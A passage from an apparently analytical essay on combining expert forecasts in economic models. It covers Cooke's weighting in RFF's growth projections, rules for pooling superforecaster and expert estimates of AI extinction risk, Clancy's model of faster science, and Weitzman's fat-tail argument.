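Cooke's method, named after the risk analyst Roger Cooke, uses a test instead of experts' ratings of their own confidence. Cooke worked on its best-known use in climate economics, a set of projections by Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington. For *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) needed probabilities for economic growth up to 2300, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

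RFF started with a statistical model that uses data from 113 countries since 1900 to produce 2,000 possible growth paths. Some of the extreme paths are hard to believe. Growth of 5% a year until 2300 would make people more than 800,000 times as rich as today, with an average income above $10 billion. The US National Academies had recommended combining such models with expert judgment, so RFF interviewed ten growth economists in 2019 and 2020, each for about two hours. The economists included Daron Acemoglu, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones, whose models of AI risk are discussed above.

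Nine of them first answered 11 test questions. According to the online appendix by Rennert and colleagues, these included China's average growth from 1980 to 2017, the typical error in official five-year forecasts of US growth, and how many days it takes to enforce a contract in rich countries. For each question, the economists gave a median and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer.

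The method scores these answers in two ways. Statistical accuracy measures how well the true answers fit the stated probabilities. About one answer in ten should fall outside the 90% ranges, and half should fall below the medians. A well-calibrated person would have four or more of the 11 answers fall outside their ranges only about 2% of the time, so that result would suggest poor calibration. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, which stops people from scoring well with uselessly wide ones.

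Anyone whose accuracy score is below 0.05 gets no weight. For the others, the weight is proportional to accuracy times informativeness:

| Economist | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.673 | 30% |
| 6 | 0.327 | 1.131 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.829 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.215 | 1.094 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.659 | 8% |
| 7 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.018 | 1.087 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.894 | 0 |
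| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.727 | 0 |

This was a good result by the standards of the field. In 49 earlier panels with 530 experts, three-quarters fell below the 0.05 threshold.

The test seems better at identifying poor judges than at ranking good ones. Rennert and colleagues checked whether the differences could be luck by shuffling the answers among the economists 1,000 times. In about two-thirds of the shuffles, the best accuracy score was higher than the real panel's best. The real panel's worst score was more unusual, since the worst score was higher in about nine in ten shuffles. The economists differed by more than chance in how narrow their ranges were. But accuracy has a larger effect on the weights, so there is little reason to think economist 1 deserved ten times the weight of economist 7. A version of the method that chooses the threshold to maximise the combined score would have given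 economist 1 all the weight. RFF rejected it because the result would have depended on one person.

### What the growth panel changed

The panel expected slower growth than the statistical model, and its combined range was narrower. The panel gave a 1% chance that rich countries' income per head would grow by more than 4.4% a year over the long run. Weighting the experts equally gave slightly higher medians than weighting them by performance, but the difference almost disappeared by 2300.

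RFF gave the panel no weight in 2030 and raised its weight steadily to 100% in 2200, where it stayed, so the panel's weight was about 41% in 2100. It then adjusted the probabilities of the 2,000 growth paths to match the combined forecast. For example, if a tenth of the paths led to incomes that had a 5% probability in the combined forecast, each of those paths counted half as much as before.

The projections, a new climate model and new discounting together raised the social cost of carbon by a third to a half compared with an earlier version of Nordhaus's model. Rennert and colleagues estimated the cost at $61 with a discount rate starting at 3% and $168 with one starting at 2%. The discount rate therefore mattered much more than the choice between performance weights and equal weights could have.

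Discounting also determined how much the extreme growth paths mattered. In the model, climate damage is proportional to GDP, so damage is extremely large in extremely rich futures. With a constant 3% discount rate, removing the richest 1% and poorest 1% of futures cut the social cost of carbon from $194 to $96. RFF instead used the textbook formula, in which the discount rate rises with growth, and the same trimming changed the result by less than 1.5%.

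This solution should also work for a modeller worried about a few forecasts of explosive AI growth. It does not help with extreme forecasts of extinction, because the expected loss still rises in proportion to the probability.

The projections briefly influenced US policy. The government's interim estimate of the social cost of carbon in 2021 was $51 a tonne, and President Biden had ordered a working group to update it following the National Academies' advice. The Environmental Protection Agency used RFF's projections in its 2023 update, which raised the central estimate to about $190. President Trump disbanded the working group by executive order in January 2025.

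### What the panel left out

One economist's forecasts included events that would end civilisation. RFF excluded them, saying such events were outside the survey's scope and distorted the combined result. This is defensible if the modeller wants growth forecasts that assume civilisation survives and adds the risk of extinction separately, as the Stern Review did through its discount rate. But RFF set its discount rates to match market interest rates and did not add an extinction forecast, so its calculation omitted the most extreme risk raised on the panel.

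The panel also had trouble with conditional forecasts. RFF wanted growth rates without the effects of climate change, because the model subtracts climate damage later. Only two of the ten economists adjusted their forecasts for this, and several said they couldn't separate climate change from everything else that might slow growth. The model may therefore count some climate damage twice.

Performance weights are useful only to the extent that the test questions resemble the forecast. Knowing how long it takes to enforce a contract is some evidence of economic judgment, but forecasting growth in 2300 is a very different task. Researchers have validated Cooke's method by using some test questions to predict performance on others, but this doesn't show that the weights work for forecasts centuries ahead.

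There are no past cases of extinction to use as test questions. The closest substitutes are questions on pandemics, wars and AI progress, and the choice among them could decide which group scores better. Judging by the XPT's resolved questions, the experts would do better on a test made up of AI benchmarks, while the superforecasters would do better on one about hydrogen prices and carbon capture. Neither test would show who is better at estimating the chance of extinction.

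## How should a modeller combine or choose between the two groups?

A modeller has no test questions on extinction for weighting the superforecasters' forecast against the experts', and therefore has to pick one, merge them or show readers both. The choice of merging method matters, because two standard methods can give results ten times apart.

### The options, applied to AI extinction

The table applies each option to the XPT's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. S is the superforecasters' probability, E is the experts', and w is the weight on the superforecasters.

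| Option | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters only | S | 0.38% |
| Experts only | E | 3% |
| Linear pool | wS + (1 − w)E | 1.69% if w is 0.5, 1.04% if w is 0.75 |
| Geometric mean of odds | (odds of S)ʷ × (odds of E)¹⁻ʷ | 1.07% if w is 0.5, 0.64% if w is 0.75 |
| Median of everyone | Middle of all individual answers | Between 0.38% and 3% |
| Separate runs | Model(S) and Model(E) | Two results |
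| Break-even value | The probability at which benefits equal costs | Readers compare it with their own estimate |

The linear pool averages the two groups' probabilities, which gives 1.69%. The geometric mean takes the square root of the product of their odds. The superforecasters' odds are about 1 to 262 and the experts' about 1 to 32, so the result is about 1 to 92, or 1.07%. The difference can reverse a decision. In Jones's model of AI adoption, with γ at 3 and the 5.3% growth that AI specialists expect, the highest acceptable risk is 1.4%. Society should therefore adopt the AI if the modeller uses the geometric mean, but not if they use the linear pool.

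The median across all participants depends on whom the organisers invited. The XPT had roughly three superforecasters for every AI expert, so its overall median is probably close to the superforecasters' figure. If the Forecasting Research Institute had recruited 300 AI experts with the same range of opinions, the median would have moved towards 3% without any new evidence.

A modeller can still run the model separately for each group and average the results. This matches the linear pool only if the result is proportional to the probability. The XPT's medians for extinction from all causes are equivalent to hazards of 0.013% and 0.079% a year. If those hazards never changed, humanity would last about 7,700 years on average under the lower one and 1,300 under the higher, which average to 4,500 years. Averaging the hazards first gives 0.046% a year and only 2,200 years. If one group is right,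 4,500 is the better answer, because every century that humanity survives is evidence for the lower hazard.

### When each rule is correct

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which each pooling rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. If there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters' picture of AI is accurate and a 25% chance that the experts' is, the ordinary rules of probability give the linear pool, which is the average of the two groups' probabilities weighted by those chances.

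Multiplying the odds is correct when both groups started from the same prior probability, π, and then saw independent evidence:

combined odds = (odds of S) × (odds of E) × (1 − π)/π

With a prior of 0.1%, both forecasts reflect evidence of danger, and combining them gives a 10.5% chance of extinction, which is higher than either forecast. With a prior of 50%, both reflect evidence of safety, and combining them gives 0.012%. This rule doesn't suit the XPT, because its participants spent months sharing their arguments, but it shows that the right answer can lie outside the range between the two forecasts.

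According to Tammet and colleagues, the geometric mean is correct when, for example, both reports repeat the same evidence. That sounds more like the XPT, but it can't explain forecasts that differ eightfold, because people with the same prior and evidence should give the same probability.

The best argument for the geometric mean is that it keeps an outcome's probability low when any one expert has all but ruled it out. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw anything. The geometric mean puts most of the probability on the third bed, as it should, while the linear pool gives it only 49.98%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes the method as averaging the experts' evidence. The geometric mean also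 seems more accurate on ordinary questions. Commenters on the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that it beats the linear pool on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. This is weak evidence for extinction forecasts, since errors in tiny probabilities barely affect scores.

The essay argues for the linear pool, partly because decisions depend on probabilities, not log odds. If a policy's expected cost is a probability times a loss, a modeller who thinks either group might be right should average the two expected costs, which is the same as averaging the probabilities.

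The essay's first argument is that the linear pool keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of their odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%. A modeller could rescale the figures, but then the probability of one event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the others. This is awkward for extinction forecasts, because the XPT asked about several causes and about the total.

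A very low probability doesn't always reflect special knowledge either. Before 20 coin flips, almost anyone would give any particular sequence of heads and tails about a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who gives one sequence a 10% chance is claiming to know something unusual. A very low forecast of extinction could come from careful study, or it could be the forecaster's view before studying the question.

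The arguments favour the linear pool for a model of costs and benefits. The main reservation is that it treats the groups' views as rival theories, one of which must be right. Many forecasters already allow for the possibility that their opponents are right, so a superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% may include some weight on the experts' view.

### How extreme answers affect each rule

Suppose nine forecasters put a risk at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 10%. The average is about 1%, and the tenth forecaster accounts for 99% of it. The geometric mean is about 0.02%. If the tenth forecaster instead says one in a trillion, the average is 0.009%, slightly below the other nine forecasters' estimate, but the geometric mean is 0.0016%, less than a fifth of that estimate.

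When a cost is proportional to a tiny probability, the average of the forecasts depends mostly on the highest estimates. A geometric mean doesn't, but very low estimates can pull it arbitrarily close to zero. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, whose geometric mean is about 3%. Their average is about 25%, and would still be about 25% if the lower forecast were one in a billion.

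Both problems occur in the XPT. Five superforecasters put the total risk of extinction at zero, and even one zero makes the geometric mean of all the forecasts zero. About one participant in twenty put the probability of extinction from AI at 37% or more. Their answers alone would contribute at least 1.8 percentage points to an average of all the answers, more than the 1.69% from averaging the two groups' medians.

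Discarding such answers is right in some cases but not in others. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines asking ten people about the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another commenter replies with a case where the outlying answer is correct, in which ten people are asked whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the sequence's length and say one in 100 million, while the tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the covid-19 virus and says one in ten. The ten probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can get both right.

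A median limits the effect of a few mistaken extreme answers, as in the lottery example, but it also ignores a few extreme answers that are right, as in the virus example. Averaging the two groups' medians is a compromise that ignores extreme individuals but still gives weight to an extreme group. This is reasonable if individual answers are noisy and the difference between the groups reflects something real.

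### Clancy's three-to-one odds

Clancy estimates a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right about extinction and the experts are wrong. Two of the reasons are that people who predicted others' forecasts well gave low estimates, and that the most worried participants were pessimistic in general. As discussed above, both are weak evidence. Clancy also looks at the experts' track record. For a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. But even if 2.75 had been the correct expectation, the chance of one attack or none would have been about one in four.

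Clancy then adds two coin-flips. If the experts are right about the danger, there is a 50% chance that the discoveries behind it have already happened, so slowing science would come too late. There is also a 50% chance that faster science would get humanity through the danger sooner. The chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk is then

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

He calls this level of precision "a bit of a fiction". He accepts that a 6% chance could decide the matter if the losses in those worlds are large enough, and that one could calculate an expected value from these probabilities. He declines to do so because he distrusts models that extrapolate far beyond historical experience. He regards this model as closer to a thought experiment, useful for checking whether a person's judgments are consistent. He instead bases his advice to pursue faster science and safety separately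 on the economists' principle that separate problems call for separate policies.

The distrust is reasonable, and it applies more to the extinction forecasts than to the benefits of science, which have a long historical record. But a foundation still has to decide whether to fund faster science. If it provides the funding without calculating the expected loss, it is acting as if that loss were small.

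### The expected value Clancy left out

The calculation in this section is new and not Clancy's. It gives the superforecasters' case a weight of 75% and the experts' case 25%, at first without the coin-flips. The yearly extinction risk in the time of perils is

0.75 × 0.00016% + 0.25 × 0.02286% ≈ 0.0058%

The experts' forecasts account for 98% of this risk, although they have only a quarter of the weight. Averaging the gains from a year of science in the same way gives 0.028 population-years in the realistic health model and 0.136 in the simplified one. Dividing these gains by the risk, with Clancy's small correction for extinction before the regime ends, gives the value of the future at which science breaks even: about 490 population-years in the realistic model and 2,350 in the simplified one.

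The table shows how the result for the realistic model depends on the weight.

| Weight on experts | Yearly extinction risk | Share of risk from experts | Break-even future (population-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00016% | 0% | 18,967 |
| 1% | 0.0004% | 59% | 7,900 |
| 5% | 0.0013% | 88% | 2,300 |
| 25% | 0.0058% | 98% | 490 |
| 50% | 0.0115% | 99% | 230 |
| 100% | 0.0229% | 100% | 95 |

In a weighted average of the two groups' estimates, the experts' estimate accounts for most of the risk unless its weight is below 0.7%. A modeller who is 95% sure the superforecasters are right should still use a break-even value one-eighth of the one implied by the superforecasters' estimate.

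With the same forecasts and 75–25 weights, the geometric mean gives a yearly risk of only 0.00055% and a break-even future of about 5,100 population-years. At Davidson's 0.2% discount rate, the future is worth 1,750 population-years, so society should pause science under the linear pool but continue it under the geometric mean.

Clancy's coin-flips also make a large difference. If the danger that the experts forecast counts only in the 6.25% of cases where the pace of science affects it, the yearly risk falls to about 0.0015%. The break-even value of the future rises to roughly 1,800 population-years in the realistic model and 8,900 in the simplified one. A reader who values the future at 1,000 population-years should then support faster science, whereas the 75–25 weights alone would favour a pause. At the Stern Review's 0.1% discount rate, the future is worth 6,000, and the realistic model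 favours a pause even with the coin-flips. So a person can agree with Clancy that faster science is more than 90% likely to be good and still think that its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit.

### Catastrophic tails

Both groups could also be too optimistic. A 2% chance that the yearly risk is ten times what the experts' forecasts imply would add 0.0046% a year, almost as much as the two groups' cases together. A 0.2% chance that it is a hundred times what they imply would add the same amount. If probabilities fall no faster than the possible harm grows, the total depends on how many of these more extreme cases the modeller includes.

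Martin Weitzman made this problem famous in climate economics with *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He gave equal weight to 22 published studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, then allowed for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated about a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and about a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

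His "dismal theorem" shows why such estimates matter. A modeller can learn a lot about common outcomes from past data, but very little about extreme ones. A modeller who accounts for uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary has to use a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. In the standard utility functions, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. As outcomes get worse, this value rises faster than their probability falls, so the expected benefit of preventing the worst outcomes is infinite.

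The obvious reply is that no society would pay an unlimited price. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. With Weitzman's kind of utility function, society should pay this even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰ or far smaller.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) gives an example in which a fat tail hardly matters once the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. The thin-tailed forecast gives a 0.0045% chance of more than 20°C, and the fat-tailed one gives 1.7%. Without a ceiling, the expected value of an extra dollar is 13 times today's value under the thin-tailed forecast and infinite under the fat-tailed one. If the value stops rising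 at 10°C, where people in his example have lost 91% of their consumption, his formulas give about 12.6 and 12.8 times today's value.

Weitzman anticipated this reply, and he puts a floor under consumption himself, based on something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation. But the answer then depends on a number that nobody knows, and he argues that cutting off the tail somewhere else only hides the same problem. This is a good argument against ignoring extreme outcomes, but a modeller can't use it to decide how much weight to give them.

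The harm from extinction is limited to the loss of the whole future, but the value of that future can itself have a fat tail. Clancy points out that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a population a billion times larger, lasting for billions of years, is worth at least a million population-years. That is more than enough to favour a pause even with the superforecasters' probabilities.

Taken this far, the argument lets the most extreme respondent decide the policy, whatever the others estimate. Anyone could reverse it by naming a larger future or a higher risk, then reverse it again by claiming that a pause in science has some tiny chance of causing extinction. A modeller should therefore give a tail estimate much weight only if it comes with reasons that other people can examine. Requiring proof would be too strict, because there can be no proof about an event that has never happened.

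Nordhaus suggests a useful test of whether a policy depends on tail events. An engineer deciding how far from a fault to allow buildings can plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 and then in 10,000. The engineer can stop if the safe distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, the policy depends on the tail. He adds that a tail matters only if the policy can affect it, so asteroids too large to deflect are no reason to spend more on deflection. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011), the published version of his argument, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

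### Reporting results that readers can use

A modeller should report the results under each group's forecasts before giving any pooled figure. A break-even future of 490 population-years matches neither group's view, and readers who see only that number can't tell that it comes almost entirely from the experts. A modeller who does pool the forecasts should state the pooling rule and the weights, and repeat the calculation without the highest few per cent of answers, as in Nordhaus's test.

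Break-even values let readers use their own judgment. The weight itself can have one. For a future worth 1,000 population-years, a year of science in Clancy's realistic model returns 64 times the benchmark under the superforecasters' numbers and −459 times under the experts'. The average is zero when the experts' weight is

64/(64 + 459) ≈ 12%

With both coin-flips included, the break-even weight on the experts is about 45%. Many people who couldn't choose between a weight of 20% and one of 30% could still say whether the experts deserve more than 12%, or less than 45%. For these people, the argument about whether it is too late to slow the danger matters more than the exact weight on each group.

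A modeller doesn't need to settle every disagreement between the groups. In Clancy's model, science is clearly worth funding under both groups' estimates of ordinary pandemic deaths, and in Jones's adoption model the choice of group matters only for some values of γ. Money for new forecasts should go to questions that could change a decision. For Clancy's model, the most useful question is whether an engineered pandemic could kill everyone.
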